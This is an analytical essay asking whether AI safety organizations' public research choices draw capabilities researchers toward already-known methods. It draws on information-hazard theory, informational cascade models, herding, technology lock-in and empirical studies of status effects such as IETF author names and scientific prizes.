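# Do safety organizations' visible research choices steer capabilities attention?

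## What exactly is the claim, and what would make it true?

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, institutes and company teams whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Some belong to companies that also build frontier models, the most advanced systems of their day. Outsiders can see much of what a safety organization chooses to work on, because it publishes, hires, gives talks and releases tests for AI systems. Some people in the field worry that these visible choices draw the attention of researchers who aim to make AI more powerful. For example, a method might sit in the public literature for years with few users until a respected safety organization takes it up, which prompts those researchers to look into it too.

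The claim is that when a respected safety organization publicly takes up a method that others already know, capabilities researchers adopt it sooner or in greater numbers than they otherwise would have, and AI capabilities advance as a result.

This claim is easily confused with two others, which need different evidence. One is that safety researchers invent new capabilities methods. If a safety team devises a new training technique and a product team then uses it, the effect comes from the safety team's discovery. That could well be the larger effect, but the claim here is about methods that are already public, where the organization only shows its interest.

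The other claim is that warnings about AI attract people to building it. The usual example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start that organization, and that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder. But Yudkowsky began as a proponent of speeding up "the singularity", according to Hagey (2025) in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, so some of that influence may have come from enthusiasm rather than alarm. The example also concerns careers and investment, not the choice of one known technique over another.

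### Why one technique can serve both purposes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines technical safety research as work on "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able or more useful, whatever its effect on risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes the two by what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers, who try to make a system behave as people intend, have to show what nobody can make it do. Even when a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, which a capabilities researcher would consider a triumph, a safety researcher wants to know about the other 0.1%.

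These definitions sort research by its aim, but the same technique can fit either aim. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains that a researcher can raise a measure of safety on its own, or can improve the model's general accuracy and reasoning, which raises the safety measure along with everything else. The paper calls the general improvement a capabilities externality. Truthfulness, for example, consists of accuracy, calibration (being confident only as often as one is right) and honesty, so a researcher who makes a model more truthful by making it more accurate has made it more capable in general. Training on user preferences also improves general capabilities, since users prefer smarter models. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs.

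Two years later, a larger group that included both of them measured the overlap in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They took 26 chat models' scores on twelve capabilities benchmarks and found the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on that dimension as its capabilities score, then compared these scores with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks. The correlation with capabilities was 78.7% for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these tests of "alignment with human preferences" were about as closely correlated with capabilities as the capabilities benchmarks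 were with each other.

This is a correlation across models. Larger models do better on both kinds of benchmark, but that doesn't mean every technique that raises an MT-Bench score makes a model more capable. The overlap also varies across areas of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can improve anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike those a model has seen before, without much change in general capabilities. Capabilities researchers would find far more worth copying in a safety organization's work on a new way of learning from preferences than in its work on anomaly detection.

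### What outsiders can see

A research signal is anything outsiders can see of an organization's research choices. The kinds differ a good deal in how much they reveal.

- A paper shows both the choice and what came of it. Most of the people who wrote *Safetywashing* worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and their paper showed readers that the Center thought principal component analysis, a very old statistical tool, worth applying to safety benchmarks.
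- A talk can reveal an interest months before the paper. A speaker who spends half the hour on one technique has told the audience something.
- A job advertisement that asks for experience with a named technique reveals a plan before there are any results.
- A grant shows what a funder will pay for. Hendrycks and Mazeika's acknowledgements, for example, include a fellowship from the Open Philanthropy Project.
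- A benchmark invites others to compete on it. MACHIAVELLI, which scores how far AI agents seek power in text adventure games, is one; Hendrycks and Mazeika remark that good benchmarks "spur large community research efforts".
- A list of priorities is the most explicit signal of all. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is such a list, from a safety team inside a company that builds frontier models. The Singapore document is another, with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries.
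- Silence can be a signal when a group stops publishing on a subject. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several reasons why a lab might hold a result back: it could raise capabilities in general, the lab could want that advantage for itself, or the technique could be so expensive that the lab would face criticism for not using it. An outsider who notices the gap has to guess.

Papers are difficult to use as evidence for the claim because they contain results. Someone who reads a paper and tries its method may have been persuaded by the results, and might have been equally persuaded by the same results from an unknown group. In that case, the method spread because it worked. A job advertisement contains no results, so anyone who acts on it is responding to the organization's interest. Signals like this would allow a cleaner test, though far fewer people notice them.

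### Attention hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can create risk. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people toward "particularly potent or relevant ideas or data", even if these are already public. A safety team creates an idea hazard if it publishes a wholly new capabilities method, but at most an attention hazard if it shows interest in an old one.

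Why should it matter if people hear again about something they could have looked up? Bostrom's answer is that knowing of an option is different from picking it out. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the most effective, and anyone who points to a few strong candidates shortens the search. (He adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire.)

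The argument requires a signal that picks out useful techniques more reliably than chance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory knows of N techniques, exactly one of which would help it much, and tries them in random order. On average it needs (N + 1)/2 trials to find the good one. Now suppose an outside signal picks out n of the techniques, and the laboratory tries those first. If the shortlist contains the good technique with probability q, the signal saves (qN − n)/2 trials on average. With 200 techniques and a shortlist of 20 that is certain to contain the good one, the signal saves 90 trials, or nine years for a laboratory that runs ten a year. If the shortlist has an even chance of containing it, the saving falls to 40 trials. If the chance is one in ten, the saving is zero, because a random shortlist would do as well, and below that the signal slows the laboratory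 down.

The claim depends on whether a safety organization's interest in a method is evidence that the method is useful for capabilities. Bostrom's own case is easier because his defender is thinking about the adversary's best weapons, so the shortlist is bound to be a good one. A safety organization chooses methods for safety, and its choices help a capabilities researcher only to the extent that the two goals overlap. They overlap for preference learning but hardly at all for anomaly detection. Real researchers also have their own hunches and experiments to guide their search, so a signal that repeats what they already believe saves them no work.

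A hazard is also only a potential source of harm. Convergence Analysis, which wrote a guide to Bostrom's terms, stresses that something can be an information hazard even if it never causes harm. Calling a safety organization's choice of method an attention hazard therefore means that it could speed up capabilities research, not that it did.

In at least one documented case outside AI, an adversary wrote that its enemy's stated concerns had drawn its attention to a type of weapon. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's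 Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological weapons, wrote that the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War, yet his own side had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". It had done so, he wrote, by voicing worry again and again about how easy they were to make. The two men started a program the next month.

This case closely fits Bostrom's argument, because the idea was old, the group had not yet pursued it, and a worried opponent drew attention to it. But George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda might have turned to biological weapons without any help from American officials.

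The program that this attention prompted also came to very little. Al-Zawahiri, unhappy with the first scientist's results, dismissed him in 2000, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory after the invasion. Peter Bergen reviewed the wider record in CTC Sentinel (2026) and found that terrorists produced only crude weapons of this kind because the barriers to entry were so high. This is less reassuring about AI than it might seem, because a company that already has the chips and engineers can try a published training method in a way that al-Qaeda could never try microbiology.

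### The five links

For the claim to hold of a particular method, five things have to be true.

1. Capabilities researchers see the signal. They may not, if it circulates only among safety researchers or drowns among the other papers of the week.
2. Some of them try the method because of the signal. This link breaks if they think a safety organization's taste has no bearing on their own goals, if they had already planned the experiment, or if published results persuaded them and the organization's name did not.
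3. They adopt the method, meaning that they use it in research code or trained models and do not merely cite it. Many trials end before this point, because the method fails at a larger scale, costs too much or loses to a competitor.
4. Adoption comes earlier, or spreads wider, than it would have without the signal. If another group was about to popularize the method anyway, the signal changed little except who got the credit.
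5. Capabilities advance as a result. They do not if the method helps only with safety, or if the people who took it up put aside something better in order to do so.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. A citation count shows that researchers noticed a paper, but not whether anyone used its method. A count of users shows adoption, but explaining why people adopted the method takes further evidence.

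The last link deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A capabilities team has limited staff and computing power, so each method it tries displaces another. If a prestigious safety organization draws capabilities researchers to a mediocre technique, it slows them down. The worry about research signals rests on the assumption that safety organizations are good at picking capabilities methods, which is plausible for some organizations and some methods.

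### The common cause

The fourth link is the hardest to establish because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the signal. The signal's counterfactual effect is the difference between that and what did happen. Suppose ten teams use a method in March, when a safety organization publishes on it, and a hundred use it by December. If eighty would have been using it by December anyway, the organization brought in only twenty of the ninety new teams.

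There is good reason to think that the number is often large. Safety and capabilities researchers read many of the same papers and work with similar models, so both groups can notice when cheaper computing or the removal of some obstacle makes a method practical. The safety organization may publish first. An observer would then see a publication followed by widespread adoption, just as if the publication had caused the adoption, when both happened because the method had become practical.

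The history of science gives this explanation some support. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus independently, and Scheele and Priestley each discovered oxygen. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". Since people working apart can make the same discovery, it should not be surprising when researchers who share a literature notice the same existing idea in the same year.

The two explanations predict different things. If a method spreads because it is ripe, capabilities teams that never saw the signal should adopt it at about the same time as those that did, and equally ripe methods that no safety organization touched should spread about as fast. If it spreads because of the signal, adoption should pick up after the signal appears, most sharply among researchers who follow that organization closely. Both explanations can be true. A ripe method might have been a year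 away from wide use, and a signal might cut that to nine months. The claim would then be correct about timing, and the counterfactual effect would be three months.

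## Why would researchers follow a respected lab to a method they already know?

A researcher who knows a method but doesn't use it has either decided against it or never decided. When a respected safety organization adopts the method, she learns that people who may know something she doesn't thought it was worth their time, even though she learns nothing new about how it works.

In 1992 two papers independently showed how this kind of inference can lead sensible people to copy one another and disregard their own evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gave the example of academics who choose a topic because it is "hot". *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "informational cascade" and gave the example of a journal referee, who will lean toward rejecting a paper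 after learning that another journal has rejected it, and lean further after learning of two rejections.

### How a cascade forms

Suppose a method is equally likely to be useful or useless. Researchers decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each has her own evidence, such as a hunch or a small experiment, that points the right way 60% of the time. Each can also see what earlier researchers chose, but not their evidence.

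A rational researcher combines these by Bayes' rule. She starts with even odds, or 1, that the method is useful. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the method is useful divided by the chance of seeing it if the method is useless. Favorable evidence that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Unfavorable evidence multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so one piece of each cancels out.

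*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through the model one person at a time. The steps below assume that each person's evidence is right 60% of the time.

1. Ann goes first and has only her own evidence, so she adopts the method if the evidence is favorable and rejects it otherwise. Anyone watching can tell from her choice what her evidence was. Suppose she adopts.
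2. Bob starts from odds of 1.5, thanks to Ann. If his own evidence is favorable, the odds rise to 2.25 and he adopts. If it is unfavorable, they fall back to even, and the model assumes that he then goes by his own evidence and rejects. Either way his choice reveals what he knew. Suppose he adopts too.
3. Carol starts from odds of 2.25. Unfavorable evidence of her own would cut them only to 1.5, which is still a 60% chance that the method is useful. She therefore adopts whatever her evidence, and she is in a cascade.
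4. Dan knows that Carol would have adopted in any case, so her choice tells him nothing. He starts from the same 2.25 as she did and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

A thousand researchers might now be using the method because of what two people knew. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, their evidence would have canceled out, and Carol would have had only her own evidence to go on, as Ann did. But eventually two people in a row agree. Even when the evidence is very weak, on average fewer than four people act on their own evidence before a cascade starts.

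When each person's evidence is right with probability p, the cascade settles on the correct choice with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For p = 0.6, the crowd is wrong 31% of the time, even though its members' pooled evidence would almost certainly give the right answer. Banerjee gives a starker example with two restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who start out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second diner's evidence cancels the first's, so she falls back on the initial preference and picks A, and the other 98 follow. Banerjee calls the harm a "herd externality", because each diner who joins the crowd deprives later diners of what she knew.

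### A better-informed first mover

Everyone so far has had equally good evidence. A respected laboratory presumably has better evidence than most, a case the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers under "Fashion Leaders". If the person with the most accurate evidence chooses first, the second person works out what that evidence was, sees that it outweighs her own, and copies the choice, as does everyone after her. The cascade begins one step earlier than before, and a tiny advantage is enough. If the followers' evidence is right 60% of the time, their likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, while a leader who is right 61% of the time has a higher ratio of 0.61/0.39 = 1.56.

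Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the leader were slightly worse informed than the others, because the second person would then go by her own evidence and later people would have two opinions to learn from. The economists concede that it is "often unrealistic" for the first person to settle the matter completely, and in practice they expect the first person to have only disproportionate influence. They also point to field studies in which people trying to bring about social change did better when they worked through community leaders.

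The result depends on the leader and followers wanting the same thing. That assumption is harmless for restaurants but doubtful for AI research, because a safety organization and a capabilities laboratory share only some goals.

### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An observer at a capabilities laboratory at first thinks a known method is as likely to be useful as not. She then has a hunch that it is useless, and her hunches are right 60% of the time. Then a respected lab adopts the method.

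If that lab's choices are right about capabilities 80% of the time, its interest has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The observer's own hunch gives the method only a 40% chance of being useful. Updating on the lab's interest raises the odds to 4 × (0.4/0.6) = 2.67, or a 73% chance, so she follows the lab against her own judgment.

Now suppose the lab is a safety organization whose interest in a method is only weak evidence that the method is useful for capabilities. If it takes up 25% of the methods that are useful for capabilities and 20% of those that aren't, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. The odds that the method is useful are then 1.25 × (0.4/0.6) = 0.83, a probability of 45%, so the observer doesn't follow. She would follow only if the ratio exceeded 1.5, the strength of her own hunch.

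An observer's own test can outweigh a respected lab's choice. Say she has no prior view of a method, and a lab that is right 80% of the time adopts it. Her odds that the method is good are then 4 to 1. She runs a test that is 90% accurate, and the method fails. The odds drop to 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, a probability of 31%, so she stops copying the lab.

Researchers copy a safety organization against their own judgment only if its interest in a method is evidence about whether the method improves capabilities and if testing the method takes a lot of time or computing power. In machine learning, the amount varies enormously. A team can often try a new training trick on a small model in days, but finding out whether it still helps in the largest models can take a training run that few organizations could risk wasting.

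The illustration gives the method an even chance of being useful, which is generous, since most techniques in the literature would do little for any given laboratory. Suppose instead that the chance is 2%, and a team thinks a test is worth running whenever the chance exceeds 5%. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the chance to about 7.5%, so the team tests a method it would otherwise have left alone. A ratio of 1.25 raises it only to 2.5%, so the team still doesn't test the method.

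In this version, the signal affects only which methods the team tests, and the team decides which to keep based on its own results. This is by far the most plausible way for a research signal to influence competent engineers. It is also the hardest to detect, because engineers who are later asked why they use the method will truthfully say that it worked.

### Why cascades break

A cascade looks like overwhelming agreement but rests on very little evidence, so a small amount of news can end it. In the example with Ann and Bob, everyone after them starts from odds of 2.25. One published failure, no more informative than one researcher's own evidence, lowers those odds to 1.5. The next researcher with unfavorable evidence is then at even odds and follows her own evidence. In the 1992 version of the model, where undecided people toss a coin, even weaker news can end a cascade.

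Steady public news also corrects mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that a thousand people would end up in the correct cascade if each person's evidence was right 75% of the time. With no public news, the chance was 81%. An average of one public release of information per thousand people raised it to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%. Machine-learning researchers publish benchmark results and replications all the time, so a useless method that spread on a safety organization's name should lose its followers fairly soon.

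Researchers can also neglect a known method because of a cascade of rejection, in which each ignores it partly because everybody else does, and this kind of cascade is fragile too. In the same illustration, suppose two early researchers rejected a method and the rest followed. The odds in the method's favor are then 1/2.25 = 0.44, however many others followed. If a lab whose choices are right 80% of the time now adopts the method, the odds rise to 1.78. Even a researcher with an unfavorable hunch then puts them at 1.19, or a 54% chance, and adopts it. A safety organization with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would raise the odds only to 0.56, and even researchers with a favorable hunch would still reject the method.

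A respected lab's interest can draw researchers to a familiar method only if they neglected it for lack of evidence. If twenty teams tried the method and reported that it failed, the case against it is far stronger than two people's hunches, and one lab's interest won't overturn it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest hybrid corn in Iowa as a possible real example. Farmers there took nine years on average to adopt it after first hearing of it, and the reason they most often gave Ryan and Gross was that their neighbors had. They seem to have known about the corn and waited for others to plant it first. But Bikhchandani and colleagues think new information about the corn's performance probably set off the change, in which case it spread because it worked. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, the share planting a hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because it yielded three times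 as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

Some conditions prevent cascades from forming. Carol's choice hid her evidence because she could only adopt or reject. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that when people can choose any point on a scale, small differences in what they know usually show up in what they do, so later people can keep learning from them. A laboratory's decision to give a method 1% or 30% of its computing power could inform others in this way, but outsiders usually can't see the figure. Cascades also fail when some people have very strong private evidence. A large company that has already run the decisive experiment has no reason to consider what others chose.

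Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, asked whether someone who controlled the flow of information could prevent bad herds. They studied a planner who sees every past choice and decides how much of this history to show each newcomer. A newcomer who is shown less relies more on what she knows herself, so her choice reveals more of it, but she also makes more mistakes. They proved that when very strong private evidence is rare, no disclosure policy can keep the expected total number of mistakes finite. Paying people to go against the crowd can keep it finite. Few people would ever collect, but the planner must be able to offer substantial payments without limit.

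Less ambitious improvements are possible. In one of their examples, nearly everyone's evidence is right two-thirds of the time. When everyone can see all the earlier choices, the crowd follows the first person and is wrong about a third of the time. Hiding the first choice from the second person produces two independent opinions and lowers the crowd's chance of being wrong to about 7/27, or 26%.

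### Protecting a reputation

People may also follow others without learning anything from them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers copy each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own because they worry about how the labor market will judge them.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with real information about whether the investment will pay off, or dumb, with only noise, and neither knows which type they are. The managers care only about their employers' opinion of them, which employers revise after seeing both decisions and how the investment turns out. Scharfstein and Stein argued that the second manager copies the first because smart people tend to receive similar information, so disagreement makes both look worse.

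Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding for reputation requires managers' signals to be correlated only in a special case, such as an investment that everyone initially considers equally likely to succeed or fail. If people already lean toward thinking that the investment will pay, and the first manager invests, the second does best to invest too, even if her own information is unfavorable and unrelated to the first manager's. Investing is now the choice more likely to turn out right, and being right makes her look smart. They also showed that herding for reputation and herding on information can each occur without the other. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

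A research manager who spends a quarter's computing budget on an obscure method and fails can justify the decision more easily if a well-known lab had just taken up the same method. Reputation is therefore likely to affect large, visible projects more than private experiments, and to keep people working on a method after they get poor results themselves. Which lab's example helps the manager depends on whom the manager's superiors admire. For someone building commercial models, that is more likely to be a competitor, perhaps including its safety team, than a small nonprofit.

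### Shared tools

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that improve as more people use them. In Arthur's model, adopters know exactly what each option offers, so they infer nothing from one another's choices, but they still end up adopting the same technology.

An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), has a simple model in which two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A. Each of these people gets a + r·n_A from choosing A and b + r·n_B from choosing B, where a is larger than b, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people already using each technology, and r is the benefit each existing user adds. They choose B once its lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. If a − b is 10 and r is 0.5, B needs a lead of more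 than 20. Past that point everyone chooses B, including those who naturally prefer A, and B is locked in.

Accidents of timing that Arthur calls "small events" can decide which technology wins, and the winner need not be the better one. His example is an island where people have just begun to drive. If one side of the road gets ahead by chance, everyone soon drives on it.

Machine-learning methods become more useful as more people adopt them. Users write software libraries, find settings that work and fix bugs, and they take their skills with them when they change jobs. A safety organization that releases good code for an old method therefore makes it easier for everyone to use, whatever they think of the organization's judgment. This effect should be largest early on, between methods that are close rivals, and a job advertisement or a talk should produce hardly any of it. The method should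 also keep its users after the safety organization moves on, because each new user makes a shared tool harder to abandon, whereas a cascade stays fragile however many people join it.

Even a lasting change of this kind need not advance capabilities, since the method that lost might have served capabilities researchers equally well.

### Rivals and reminders

A company may try a method mainly to avoid being without it when a rival has it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method has a 10% chance of working and costs $1 million to try. If nobody else were interested, success would be worth $5 million to the company, or $500,000 on average, so it wouldn't try the method. But if a rival is certain to try it, the company stands to lose $20 million if the method works and only the rival has it. Ignoring the method would then lose the company $2 million on average, so the trial is worth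 its cost even though it will probably fail.

This fear depends on who shows interest in the method. A safety team inside a frontier company might prompt it, because the company's product team could be using the method within a month. A nonprofit that builds no products poses no threat of its own. A response driven by this fear should come quickly and mostly from direct competitors, and a rival that suddenly stops publishing could provoke it as easily as one that publishes a paper.

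Competition for credit makes researchers less likely to follow. Banerjee considers what happens when the first person to find the right answer gets a bigger reward than those who find it later, which he says is roughly true in academia. The smaller the reward for coming second, the longer people with their own evidence hold out before joining a crowd, though they still join if it is large enough. By publishing on an old method, a safety organization may therefore make it less attractive to an academic who wants to be first, but not to an engineer who only wants a better model.

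The remaining possibility is that researchers weren't thinking about the method until a prominent lab's interest reminded them of it. This is the simplest form of Bostrom's attention hazard. *Informative Imitation* (2026) includes a formal version, in which people can take a risky action only if one of their last few predecessors took it or if they discover for themselves whether it is worthwhile. The first visible user therefore makes the action available to those who follow. The model fits a forgotten method better than one that researchers know well and have decided not to use.

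If researchers follow the organization mainly because its work reminds them of the method, its track record shouldn't matter much. A critical paper or a mention by someone with no expertise would work nearly as well as an endorsement if enough people saw it. Many researchers would try the method soon afterward, but they would adopt it only where the trials went well.

### What people do in experiments

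Laboratory experiments can test the cascade model directly, because the experimenter knows what evidence each person has. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) credits Anderson and Holt (1997) with the first experiment to document cascades. The earlier version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

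But people copy less than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker pooled the data from many such experiments in 2010 and found that participants followed their own information more often than was good for them. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found a weaker form of the same bias in 2013, using a larger dataset and a different method. De Filippis and colleagues reported in 2022 that people give their own signal too much weight only when it conflicts with what others have done. A researcher who has passed over a method and then sees a respected lab take it up is in that situation. In the worked illustration, the observer whose hunch was right 60% of the time followed the lab that was right 80% of the time. She would not have followed it if she had believed her hunch was right more than 80% of the time. Calculations that assume perfect rationality therefore probably exaggerate how readily researchers abandon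 their own judgment.

People also mistake copied choices for independent evidence. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) had participants choose in groups of four after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. Many of the earlier choices were copies, so a rational participant would have discounted them and sometimes gone against the majority. Participants rarely did, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else. This suggests that once ten teams have followed one lab to a method, an eleventh may count ten separate endorsements instead of one.

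In most of these experiments, participants can't see one another's evidence. Researchers often can, because so much of it is published, so the experiment by Agranov and colleagues is closer to their situation. Participants guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, in a six-to-four split. They played in groups of eight for twenty rounds, each drawing one ball per round. In one version, everyone saw all the draws. In another, they also saw all the earlier guesses. The guesses added no information to the draws, so a perfectly rational player would have ignored them.

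Participants used other people's guesses anyway, and guessed better as a result. When the draws only slightly favored one color, participants who could see others' guesses chose that color 79% of the time, against 73% for those who saw only the draws. When the draws clearly favored one color, participants paid almost no attention to others' guesses. People who did well on a short intelligence test copied about as much as those who did badly. Members of groups that could see the guesses also agreed with one another more.

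If researchers behave as the participants did, a lab's choice of method should influence them most where the published results are mixed, and very little where they are clear. It could have some influence even on people who have read all the same papers as the lab, because weighing mixed results takes work and the lab's decision is a convenient summary. However, the participants were students copying anonymous equals on a question with a definite answer, and none of them had a reputation for the others to respect.

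## Does a respected name draw attention when quality is held constant?

Respected organizations often do better work than obscure ones, so they may attract attention because of the work and not the name. To separate the two, researchers need to compare works of equal quality that differ only in who seems to be behind them. Any extra attention that goes to the more respected name is a status effect. The cleanest comparisons come from outside AI.

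### Names hidden by accident

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organization, mostly of engineers and computer scientists, that writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal. In the early 2000s, the IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and announced each one in an email with its title, authors and abstract. When the clerks were busy, typically just before a meeting, they sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al."

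Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used these omissions as a natural experiment, since the clerks' workload was unrelated to how good or how well known an author was. They counted an author as high-status if that person had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job roughly like editing a journal. Their main sample was 3,719 proposals that individuals submitted between 2000 and 2003, of which the IETF eventually published 6.9%.

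Proposals from busy periods might do worse for other reasons, such as hasty writing. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore measured how much publication rates fell when "et al." hid ordinary authors, and subtracted that from the fall when it hid a chair. Having a chair among the authors raised the chance of publication by about 10 percentage points when the announcement showed the chair's name, but by only 3.4 points when it hid the name. The 6.6-point difference means that about two-thirds of a chair's advantage came from readers seeing the name in an email. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters.

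That is a large effect for such a small omission, since the proposal's front page listed every author. Apparently many people didn't open the proposal. When an announcement hid a chair's name, engineers discussed the proposal on fewer email lists. Simcoe and Waguespack think early discussion helps authors improve a proposal and keeps them from abandoning it, so a name in an announcement could improve the document itself.

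The effect disappeared among another 1,326 proposals that working groups had more or less commissioned. The IETF published 46.8% of these, and its members scrutinized them more closely than the typical submission. If AI researchers behave the same way, a respected lab's name could get a team to consider trying a method, but it would have little influence once the team had looked at it closely.

The estimate has a narrow base, since "et al." hid a chair's name on only 127 of the individual proposals. When Simcoe and Waguespack controlled for how many documents each author had already published, hiding a chair's name no longer made a measurable difference, but hiding the names of much-published authors still did. Readers may have been using an author's record to guess which proposals were good, rather than responding to prestige alone. That guess seems to have been fair, because patents cited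 the chairs' published documents about as often as other people's. If the chairs had been held to a lower standard, their documents should have been cited less often.

This may only partly apply to safety organizations, because an IETF chair's record was in the kind of work other IETF engineers wanted to do.

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, tested a cruder mark of status, the citation count. They surveyed 9,380 researchers about papers the researchers had recently cited, and in a random 15% of cases they first showed how often each paper had been cited and how it ranked in its field. Seeing this lowered the ratings of papers in the bottom half of the ranking but did not substantially change the ratings of those in the top half. This suggests that a method may be judged less favorably because few people use it. The respondents already knew the papers,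 and Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger on people seeing them for the first time.

In the same survey, researchers reported that 54% of their citations were to work that had at most a minor influence on their research choices. This is a reason for caution about several of the studies below, which measure attention by counting citations.

### Prizes and the topics they honor

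A prize is in some ways closer to the case of a safety organization working on a known method. Scientists learn little from a prize about how the honored topic works, but they learn that a respected committee thinks well of it. That could draw people in, or put them off by suggesting that someone has already done the best work.

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) collected data on 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and on 11,539 topics associated with the winners. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had no associated prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize. They matched the topics on six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of highly cited scientists working on the topic.

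The prizewinning topics and their matches began to diverge in the year after the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches and attracting 37% more new entrants. They had also gained 47% more of their discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so the growth did not come only from established scientists changing topics. But only about 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches.

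Jin and colleagues rightly describe their test as non-causal. Topics matched on everything the researchers measured up to the day of the prize can still differ in what specialists expected to happen next. Suppose two topics have identical records, but someone has just found a way to run the key experiment in one of them at a tenth of the cost. The publication counts don't show this yet, but the prize committee and everyone else in the field know about it. The committee honors that topic, which then grows quickly, as it would have without the prize. This is the same common-cause problem as before, with a prize committee in place of a safety organization.

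Growth was greater when the prize honored recent work, which fits both explanations. Prizes may influence researchers most when a topic is young, or committees may find it easiest to spot a coming boom at that stage. Jin and colleagues found that funding stayed flat after the prize among 2,853 topics with money from the US National Institutes of Health, so at least in medical research, bigger grants alone do not explain the growth.

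A study of a single honor gives further reason to doubt that prizes cause the whole 40%. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints accomplished American life scientists as investigators, a very prestigious award for someone in mid-career. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, looked at papers the winners had published before their appointment, whose quality the award couldn't have changed. Citations to these papers rose afterward, compared with a matched sample, but the boost was small and soon over. If the award did so little for the winner's own papers, it is hard to see a prize alone adding two-fifths to the output of a whole topic for a decade. (The boost was significantly larger when a paper's quality was uncertain or the winner had been less prominent, much as names mattered more for the IETF's unscreened proposals.)

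### When the neighbors lose

Status can also pull attention away from related work. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018), in *Status Spillovers*, studied the same Howard Hughes appointments but examined other people's papers instead of the winners'. They started with 1,950 papers that 393 winners had written in the two years before their appointment, and used the US National Library of Medicine's measure of similarity to find older papers by other people on nearly the same subjects. They compared each of these older papers with a random paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue.

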